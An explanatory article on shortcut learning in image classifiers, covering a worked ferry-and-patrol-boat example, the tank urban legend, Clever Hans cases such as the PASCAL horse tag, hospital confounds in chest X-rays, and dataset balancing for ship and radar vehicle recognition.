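# Shortcut learning in classifiers and how to build datasets that prevent it

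## How a ship classifier can learn the sea instead of the ship

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a property of the data that its builders did not want it to use. In the standard example, an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. It then does well on new pictures of cows in meadows but misses a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment about cows in pastures and camels in deserts, where a network can reduce its error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones.

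The link between animal and landscape comes from how people collect the pictures. Much of the research on shortcuts is therefore about building datasets that break this link before training, by gathering more varied pictures, adding noise, swapping backgrounds, making edited copies, or evening out the proportions.

### How training turns labelled images into a rule

To build a ship classifier, an engineer collects photographs and people label each one, for example as "ferry" or "patrol boat". The classifier is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers (the weights) that turns a photograph's pixel values into a probability for each class. The weights start out random. In each training step, the network processes a batch of photographs, and a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is large when the network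 gives the right label a low probability. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation, because it aims to minimise the average error on the training examples.

As Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the network gets images and labels but no information about what defines either class. Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm will find. The network can therefore learn any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether it lies in the hull, the water or a photographer's stamp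 in the corner.

### The fleet example

Suppose an archive of 1,000 photographs with the following contents.

| | Calm water | Rough water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Patrol boats | 25 | 475 | 500 |

These numbers come from an invented archive, which lets the reader see all the arithmetic. There seems to be no recorded case of a network that told ship types apart by the state of the sea. The closest documented cases are of boats recognised by the water around them and vessels detected by their wakes.

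Here the shape of the hull is the *core feature*, which the builders want the classifier to use. The state of the water is a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier should recognise. The link between water and label is a *spurious correlation* if it holds in the archive but not where the classifier will be used. A *group* is all the examples with the same class and the same value of the shortcut feature, so the archive has four groups. Ferries in rough water and patrol boats in calm water are the *minority groups*, the rare ones that don't fit the correlation.

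The rule "rough water means patrol boat, calm water means ferry" correctly classifies 475 ferries and 475 patrol boats, or 950 of the 1,000 photographs. Spray and odd angles can make the hull hard to identify, so we assume that a rule based on the hull alone is 90% accurate in every group. That rule would classify 900 photographs correctly.

| Test photographs | Sea rule | Hull rule |
|---|---|---|
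| Same proportions as the archive | 95% | 90% |
| Sea and ship independent (250 in each group) | 50% | 90% |
| Minority groups only | 0% | 90% |

A feature's *predictivity* is how often it gives the right label on its own. In the archive, predictivity is 95% for the water and 90% for the hull, so the sea rule has a higher average accuracy there than the hull rule. But *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 0% for the sea rule and 90% for the hull rule.

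### Why the most accurate classifier follows the sea

A network can combine the two cues, but in this archive that does not help. If a photograph shows rough water and a hull that looks like a ferry's, the water alone gives odds of 19 to 1 for a patrol boat, because rough water appears in 95% of patrol boat photographs and 5% of ferry photographs. The hull alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for a ferry, because the hull looks like a ferry's in 90% of ferry photographs and 10% of patrol boat photographs. If the two cues are independent given the class, meaning that hulls are equally easy to misread in either kind of water, the odds multiply to 19 × 1/9, or slightly more than 2 to 1 for a patrol boat.

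Counting the photographs gives the same answer. Of the 475 patrol boats in rough water, about 47.5 have a hull that looks like a ferry's, and of the 25 ferries in rough water, about 22.5 do. The counts for calm water are the same with the two classes swapped. Over the whole archive, the cues disagree on about 140 photographs. The water indicates the correct class in 95 of these and the hull in 45, so a classifier with only these two cues is most accurate when it always follows the water. The hull then affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 171 to 1 when the cues agree and about 2 to 1 when they disagree.

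*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) gives the general form of this calculation. For two classes, and cues that are independent given the class, the log-odds given both cues are the sum of the log-odds given each cue, minus the log-odds before seeing the picture. With 500 ships of each kind, that last term is zero. The sea rule is therefore the best answer to the data the engineer supplied. The training has no fault to fix, and longer training or a better optimiser would only bring the network closer to that rule.

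Arjovsky and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose in a task that involved telling handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another. In the test set they reversed the link, so colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network, trained on grey digits, reached 73.0% on the test set.

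This is only one way a classifier can learn a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call it a structural failure, because the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to include the spurious feature. In their dermatology example, a network relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so ignoring it reduces accuracy on those data, but a system that helps make the diagnosis will have to classify skin without ink.

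In many perception tasks, though, the core feature is good enough by itself. With sharper photographs, the hull might be right 99% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1, and the most accurate classifier would then follow the hull when it disagreed with the water. D'Amour and colleagues argue that training often fails even then, because many different predictors reach about the same accuracy and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They found that training runs that differed only in random seed could pick up different shortcuts. Networks also rely on easy cues more than the odds justify, even when the core feature determines the label perfectly, as in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). The fleet calculation therefore gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for a shortcut, and a classifier may still rely on the water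 when the hull is the more reliable cue.

### Four kinds of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used a toy task to show where shortcuts fall among the rules a network could learn. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

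Most possible rules fail on the training pictures. For example, "star if there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of exactly the same kind. These rules overfit, because they depend on accidental details of particular examples. A ship classifier would overfit if it had memorised a certain cloud or gull in each photograph.

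Shortcuts and the intended rule both work on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. A network can tell the stars from the moons in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. If the data change in a systematic way, the shortcuts fail but the intended rule, here shape, still works. When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between position and shape, their network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

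They add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. The architecture therefore partly determines which shortcuts a network can take. A convolutional network could presumably still learn to count white pixels, and nothing in the training pictures shows which of the three rules is the right one.

### Four names for the trouble

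Papers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans" almost interchangeably, but Steinmann and colleagues distinguish them. They define a spurious correlation as one in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The fleet archive contains the correlation regardless of who trains on it, but a network that classified ships by their hulls would not be using a shortcut.

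They also distinguish two origins of the correlation. If patrol boats put to sea in weather that keeps ferries in port, the correlation is world-induced, meaning it exists however the photographs are taken. If the photographer visited the ferry terminal only in July, it is sampling-induced. Enlarging the archive with a more representative sample of the same coast would weaken the sampling-induced correlation but preserve the world-induced one.

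In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things. A vessel's duty would be one here, since it determines both the kind of ship the owner orders and the weather the ship sails in. Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, a usage Steinmann and colleagues advise against. Another machine-learning term for a shortcut is "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and failed when he could not see their faces.

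*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines spurious correlations in terms of attributes that occur in more than one class, which fits the fleet and its four groups. Steinmann and colleagues object to limiting the idea to imperfect correlations, because a perfect correlation can also be spurious. They seem right, and a perfect correlation is the worst case for the engineer. If all 500 ferries were photographed in calm water and all 500 patrol boats in rough water, the archive would hold no counterexample to the sea rule.

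### Why a random split does not expose a shortcut

Engineers commonly shuffle the data, train on most of it and test on the rest. This is a *same-distribution test* (also called i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed), because the test examples are produced in the same way as the training examples. If the engineer sets aside 200 of the fleet photographs at random, about 190 will show the usual pairing of ship and sea and about 10 will not. The sea rule again scores around 95%. The hull rule scores around 90%, so an engineer who picks the model with the best test result will pick the one that relies on the shortcut.

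Such a test supports a claim about average accuracy on future photographs from the same source in the same proportions. Shuffling also discards information that could have helped. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the original handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and that the popular version of the dataset mixes the writers evenly between training and test. If the fleet photographs had come from several photographers with different habits, holding out all of one photographer's work might have shown that accuracy varied with the weather.

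The random test set contains some evidence of the problem, because the classifier gets all 10 of the exceptional photographs wrong. An engineer can find these errors by breaking the score down by group, but only if someone has recorded the state of the water in each picture, which means someone must already have suspected that the water mattered. Even then, five photographs per minority group give an unreliable estimate of accuracy.

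A *shifted test* uses data in which the correlation is different or absent (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., in the literature), such as 250 photographs from each group, so it exposes the sea rule at once. But a test set from another source may still contain the same correlation. A second coastguard archive, for example, may also show patrol boats in storms. Real datasets can have this problem too. In the question-answering experiments of *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), models trained on datasets normally used as shifted tests also learned shortcuts. Even the two less affected models relied significantly on three and four of the seven shortcuts examined.

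Two further checks work on single images. A *counterfactual example* is a copy of an example with only one property changed, given the label that is correct after the change. For instance, the water around a patrol boat is smoothed and the label stays "patrol boat". If the classifier's answer changes, the classifier was relying on the water. A *background-only control* removes the object and measures how much accuracy remains. The sea rule would still score 95% on images of empty sea.

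Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran such a control on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They erased the object and filled the hole with plausible scenery. Six representative models still identified the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This shows that the scenery carries a usable signal, but not how much a model depends on it when the object is present. In a separate test of that dependence, replacing the natural background with a plain or noise background lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points.

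### When the sea is fair evidence

Those lost points show that context often helps. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that networks classified about 35% of the test images correctly but misclassified the same objects on a random background. People use context too, as *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges, but it becomes harmful when a classifier relies on it more than on the object, as when one labelled bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds.

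The sea rule is more accurate than the hull rule when more than 90% of photographs pair ship and sea as the archive did. Its accuracy equals that percentage, while the hull rule gets 90% regardless. At a port where ferries stay in during bad weather and the 95% pairing persists, the sea rule does 5 points better than the hull rule. On a coast where both kinds of ship sail in all weathers, it does 40 points worse. The engineer cannot tell from the archive whether the pairing will be above or below 90% where the classifier is used.

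*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this comparison in its formal definition, which calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such information in deployment. In the archive, the water adds information beyond what the hull provides, because it either raises odds of 9 to 1 to 171 to 1 or shifts them in favor of the other class. The water is spurious on the all-weather coast, where it adds nothing, but is ordinary evidence at the port.

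The strict definition excludes links that weaken or reverse without disappearing. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes a synthetic test of a reversal. One cue is stable and is right 75% of the time. The other is right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other, and 10% in the test set. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had 9.9% accuracy on the test set. Using only the stable cue avoided this failure and gave about 75% accuracy, but a classifier that also used the unstable cue in reverse could reach 90%.

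Whether a model should use a cue can change from one moment to the next within a single deployment. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that uses the speed of the cars beside it. It should not follow another car through a red light. At a crosswalk, however, a neighbouring car's speed may reveal a pedestrian whom the self-driving car's own sensors cannot detect, so always ignoring neighbouring cars would make it less safe.

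Calling a correlation "spurious" is therefore a judgement about intended use. Statisticians apply the word to any correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often objected that a correlation fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not what a human would use (53), and some papers gave several reasons. A non-causal correlation can also be useful. The brightness of the night does not affect the tide but helps to predict it, because both depend on the moon.

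Bell and Wang also complain that researchers who demand generalisation rarely specify to which conditions. No correlation holds under all conditions, so requiring generalisation to all of them would make every feature spurious. The builder of a ship classifier therefore has to specify the coast where it must work.

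## First stories and first measurements, 1960s to 2018

Teachers have long warned students about shortcuts with a story about tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

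The story has the same structure as the fleet example. The weather rule passed a same-distribution test on the unused half of the photographs, then failed a shifted test on the Pentagon's photographs. Yudkowsky added that he had never found an original source for the story.

### Where the tank story came from

Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs, and whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. They also differ on whether the network learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or the effects of an accident in developing the film. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

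Writers who give a source for the story mostly cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the citations go back no further. In a 1992 article, he and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend". In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it again in nearly the same words but didn't call it a legend.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the audience at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that about 50 years earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in pictures. Fredkin had told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

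Branwen suggests that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. A project report describes a processing step that keeps edges and discards absolute brightness, which would have made Fredkin's shortcut hard to learn. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that secrecy may explain why nobody corrected the rumour.

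The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a guess, and such a failure may have occurred even though no source for it has been found. But the only first-hand account describes a question, and later versions of the story add the answer without evidence. In some of these versions, the network fails on held-out photographs from the same shoot, which is overfitting rather than a shortcut.

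Clever Hans, unlike the tank network, was real. He was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst's test separated the questioner's cues from the correct answer, just as a shifted test separates a shortcut from the correct label.

Real cases resembling the tank story have turned up since. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described one from his own laboratory in a remark reproduced by Branwen. Students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time, with each box holding a single class. The alcohol formed bubbles that differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised randomising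 the order of collection even without knowing what needs controlling. Later researchers measured background cues in radar images of vehicles and found detectors that relied on ships' wakes.

### Telling datasets apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros measured the problem by training a classifier to identify which of twelve research collections a photograph came from. The classifier was right 39% of the time. If all twelve collections had been fair samples of the same visual world, it could only have guessed, and would have been right about 8% of the time.

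*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts that Torralba and Efros needed only simple classifiers and standard image descriptors, which summarise the directions of edges and the overall layout of a scene. Researchers have since applied the same test to photographs of facial emotion, to licence plates and to 15 public collections of brain scans.

Larger collections have not removed these differences. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with modern networks and three large, varied collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The best network reached 84.7% accuracy on images held out from training, compared with 33% for guessing. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) then examined what the differences are, since a high score does not show whether a network is using the objects, the colours or something else.

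If a classifier can tell which collection an image came from, the images contain traces of how people gathered them. But a classifier trained to recognise cars might not use those traces, so Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. In one example that Branwen cites, the score of a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on the cars in PASCAL VOC, another standard collection. He points out that no score dropped to near zero in these transfers, so the classifiers had also learned something about the objects.

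These traces become shortcuts when the collection is correlated with the label. Suppose the 500 ferry photographs in the fleet archive came from a ferry company's publicity department and the 500 patrol boat photographs from a coastguard. Any sign of the source, such as the type of camera, the cropping or the usual weather, would then predict the type of ship. Before anyone trains the ship classifier, an engineer could run the dataset-naming test on photographs of a single ship type from both sources. A high score would be a warning that the shortcut is available.

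### Boats recognised by the water

The closest documented case to the fleet example involves ordinary boats. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes and 9,963 images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same group, extended the analysis.

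One was a Fisher-vector classifier, a leading method before deep networks. It describes many small patches of a grey-scale picture, summarises how they differ from 256 typical kinds of patch, and passes the result to a linear classifier. It computes separate summaries for the whole picture and for seven areas within it, so the linear classifier has separate weights for textures at the bottom of the picture. The other was a deep network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then trained further on PASCAL images.

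The benchmark scores a classifier on each class by average precision. For the class "boat", for example, the classifier ranks all the test images by how strongly it predicts a boat, and its score is high if the images that contain boats are near the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Class | Fisher-vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
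| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |

The deep network was far better than the Fisher-vector classifier on sheep and birds but only about 6 points better on boats. The Fisher-vector classifier relied mostly on water at the bottom of the picture to identify boats, while the deep network relied on the boat's outline. Someone who saw only the table could reasonably conclude that both had learned to recognise boats about equally well.

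Lapuschkin and colleagues show pictures in which a sailing boat in front of the horizon lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's "boat" score, apparently because it hid part of the water. A person blocking the view of the water also lowered the score, although people appear in almost a third of the benchmark's boat images. In the deep network, people sitting or working on a boat often raised the score.

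They then tested both classifiers on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The deep network still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. The Fisher-vector classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". The 2015 paper predicted that accuracy would drop sharply on boats out of water, but this test used only one picture. Measuring the drop would take a test set of boats in dry docks, on trailers and on beaches.

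### How a heat map divides a prediction

The evidence about water and outlines came from relevance heat maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to a prediction. Both papers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's score for a class and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among each step's inputs in proportion to their contributions.

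For example, suppose a network gives a picture a "boat" score of 8, and the last step adds 6 from a unit that responds to water and 2 from a unit that responds to hulls. The method assigns a relevance of 6 to the water unit and 2 to the hull unit. It then divides the 6 among the inputs to the water unit, and so on down to the pixels. In symbols, if z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, and R_j is the relevance of that unit, then input i receives

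R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j.

This rule keeps the total relevance constant throughout, so the relevance values of all the pixels add up to the original score. Pixels with positive values raised the score for the class, and those with negative values lowered it.

Bach and colleagues also wanted one number for how much a classifier relied on the surroundings. PASCAL VOC provides a rectangle around each object, so they calculated the outside-inside relevance ratio:

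μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the rectangle) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside it).

A high ratio means that the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings. Among the 20 classes, the Fisher-vector classifier had particularly high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which tend to appear with water and sky. The deep network's ratios were generally lower.

Because the ratio compares averages, it can understate the total effect of the background. A ship's rectangle might cover 2,000 of a picture's 10,000 pixels. If the positive relevance adds up to 4 inside the rectangle and 8 outside, the averages per pixel are 0.002 and 0.001, and the ratio is only 0.5, even though two thirds of the positive relevance comes from the surroundings.

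The rectangle also marks the object's position only roughly. If an aeroplane is climbing at an angle, its rectangle includes large corners of sky. Relevance on the object does not mean that the classifier uses the intended feature, either. The Fisher-vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep because it relied on the texture of the wool, but it ignored the animal's exact shape. A heat map shows where the useful pixels are, but not which property of them matters. If a map of the fleet classifier highlighted the sea, the engineer still could not tell whether the cue was the height of the waves, the colour of the water or the light on it.

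In the Fisher-vector calculation, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which leaves a division by almost zero. Bach and colleagues chose to avoid this by adding a stabilising term to the denominator, although relevance is then no longer conserved exactly. To check the maps, they replaced regions of the image with noise, starting with the most relevant, and found that the score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This is good evidence that the maps identify regions that affect the score, but weaker evidence about how the classifier would respond to a natural change of scene, since ordinary photographs do not contain patches of noise.

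### The horse tag, removed and pasted

The Fisher-vector and deep classifiers scored almost the same on horses. Heat maps for the Fisher-vector classifier often highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where the researchers found a small copyright tag from the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse images carried a tag, in both the training and test sets, and people had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

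Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher-vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they pasted the tag into the same picture, it reported a horse.

These edits are stronger evidence than the heat map that the classifier relied on the tag, because they changed the tag and left the rest of the picture alone. The classifier got the horse photograph wrong once the tag was removed, and pasting the tag into another picture could make it give a wrong answer there too. The deep network was a useful control because its answer stayed the same, which suggests that the editing had not spoiled the picture of the horse.

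The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse images had no tag. Many of those came from show-jumping events, where the classifier also relied on the hurdles. To find out how much of the 80.45% depended on the tag, one would have to remove it from every test image and recalculate the score.

The two classifiers had different training data, so the comparison does not by itself show that deep networks are better. The Fisher-vector classifier saw only the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images, a fairly small and uniform set. The deep network was first trained on ImageNet, which includes classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". Its PASCAL images came from the 2012 edition. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to this pretraining on ImageNet, and some of it to the way the Fisher-vector method divides images into regions.

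The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the shorter side by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually made a band of plain blue, which the network learned to use as a sign of the class. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes, and found it only after a program grouped similar maps. A person looking at heat maps can therefore miss a shortcut, especially one that looks like ordinary background, such as sky.

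### Huskies in snow and whales in waves

Two other well-known examples have changed in the retelling. The first is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built it for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that hides parts of a picture to estimate which parts matter to a prediction. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and Branwen quotes them as saying they "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

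"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. Twenty-seven graduate students with some training in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At this stage, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture the classifier had used, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

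Because the researchers had planted the shortcut, they knew the right answer and could check whether the explanation helped people find it. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't measure how often a classifier learns to rely on snow by accident. Popular accounts tend to omit that the shortcut was planted. A 2017 article that Branwen found describes the network as having learned the wrong thing by itself, and even Lapuschkin and colleagues mention the experiment without saying that the bias was deliberate.

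Branwen had argued that modern networks were unlikely to repeat the tank mistake, partly because engineers now train them on copies of each picture with altered brightness. In a 2017 Hacker News discussion of the essay, critics replied with two counterexamples. The first was a self-driving model car that had steered by the lights above it. The second was a classifier from a contest to identify individual right whales in aerial photographs, which had focused on the waves.

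Felix Laumon, who built the whale classifier, gives a different account in *Recognizing and Localizing Endangered Right Whales with Extremely Deep Neural Networks*. He had 4,237 photographs of 427 whales, 24 of which appeared in only one photograph each. His first network had a log-loss of about 5.8 on held-out photographs, which he calls "barely better than a random guess". Log-loss is the cross-entropy error, so lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all 427 whales would score about 6.06.

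Laumon slid a black box across the pictures and recorded how the network's probabilities changed. The map of these changes highlighted the waves instead of the whale's head, where each animal has a distinctive pattern of rough skin. He suspected that the whales' names were too weak a training signal for such a small dataset. Cropping the pictures to the head improved the log-loss only to about 5. He made further progress by also rotating the heads into the same position, and finished second in the contest.

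A reader on Hacker News noted that the tank network supposedly did well in its first tests, whereas the whale network never did, which is why its builder examined it. Waves may have helped the whale network a little if several photographs of one whale came from the same flight, but its score was so low that any shortcut probably didn't help much. The case is better evidence that a network can miss a small, detailed feature in a large picture.

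### New hospitals and new places

By 2018, researchers had begun to measure how much shortcuts reduce a classifier's performance in a new setting. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

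In the pooled data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking images only by which hospital they came from gave 0.861.

A network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Other networks correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. This proves that an X-ray contains enough information to identify its hospital, but, as with Torralba and Efros's test, it does not prove that the pneumonia network used that information. Differences in patients, equipment or labelling could also have caused the lower score in Indiana.

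Zech and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the correlation. They drew training sets from the same two hospitals, changing only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model performed about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the original hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one hospital, performance improved on the original hospitals' images but not on Indiana's. This is close to a direct test of the shortcut, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

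Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs from 20 camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the scene. The researchers trained a network on pictures from some locations, then tested it on other pictures from those locations and on pictures from new ones.

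The network misclassified about 19% of the pictures from familiar locations and about 41% of those from new ones. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled in new locations. Some scenery remains inside a rectangular crop, and the light, the camera angle and the animal's distance also vary between locations. An engineer who cropped the fleet archive's pictures to the ships could run into the same problem, because a hull photographed in a storm has spray across it and tilts with the waves.

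## Collecting more varied images, 2004 to 2026

The most direct remedy for a shortcut is to photograph every class under every condition. If an archive contains plenty of ferries in rough water and patrol boats in calm water, the water no longer indicates the type of ship. Researchers who recognise vehicles in radar images have had warnings since 2004 that their main dataset lacks this variety, and their attempts to collect more varied images show how hard it is to achieve.

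### What balance requires

The condition must have the same distribution in every class. If 30% of the ferry photographs show rough water, 30% of the patrol boat photographs must show it too. Rough water then doesn't change the odds that a ship is a ferry rather than a patrol boat, so a rule based only on the water does no better than guessing.

This is stricter than asking for a varied collection. The fleet archive is evenly divided between calm and rough water, yet the sea rule classifies 95% of it correctly. If 80% of the images of each ship showed calm water, the archive would look less varied, but the water would not help a network tell the ships apart. The network would also have few images of hulls in rough water to learn from, so an engineer has reason to want variety as well as balance.

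One way to balance the archive is to add photographs to the minority groups. The sea rule misclassifies every added photograph, so after n additions its accuracy on the archive is 950 / (1,000 + n). The figures in the table are for adding equal numbers of ferries in rough water and patrol boats in calm water.

| Photographs added | Accuracy of the sea rule | Odds from the water alone |
|---|---|---|
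| 0 | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| 56 | just under 90% | just under 9 to 1 |
| 188 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 426 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 900 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

With 56 additions, the water's predictivity falls just below the hull's 90%, and the most accurate classifier follows the hull when the two cues disagree. But the water gives odds of 8.96 to 1 and the hull 9 to 1, so the classifier would give nearly even odds for a ferry in rough water. A network with any bias toward the easier cue would still follow the water. Full balance takes 900 additions, which nearly doubles the archive.

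Balancing conditions one at a time can also fail. Suppose a dataset has photographs of ferries and patrol boats, and in each class half show rough water and half come from an old camera. The old camera might have taken all the rough-water photographs of ferries and all the calm-water photographs of patrol boats, with a new camera taking the rest. Neither the water nor the camera would then predict the class by itself, but together they would identify it every time. Each combination of conditions therefore has to be equally common in every class.

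Builders of ship datasets often aim for variety in the looser sense. *ABOSHIPS* (Iancu, Zelioli and colleagues, 2021) contains 9,880 images from videos filmed aboard a sightseeing boat in south-west Finland, with nine types of vessel labelled. The images show a city river, a port and an archipelago, in sun, rain and cloud. But the boat followed much the same route on 13 summer days, always between 10:15 and 16:45, and the researchers took a frame every 15 seconds. If one type of vessel always lay at the same quay, a classifier could recognise it by the quay in any weather. To rule that out, an engineer would have to count how often each type of vessel appears against each background and in each kind of weather.

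### Military vehicles and the grass around them

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from microwave echoes, so it works at night and in any weather. The ground appears as a speckled texture called clutter. Since the 1990s the standard benchmark for recognising vehicles in SAR images has been MSTAR, a US military dataset of ten vehicle types, including tanks. The vehicles stood on flat grassland, and most of the public images come from a single location. In the usual test, networks train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's downward angle) of 17 degrees and classify images taken at 15 degrees. The best networks classify about 99% of these correctly.

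*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the first warnings about this benchmark to two papers by Schumacher, Rosenbach and Schiller in 2004 and 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared, and they advised against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. In 2018 another group trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%.

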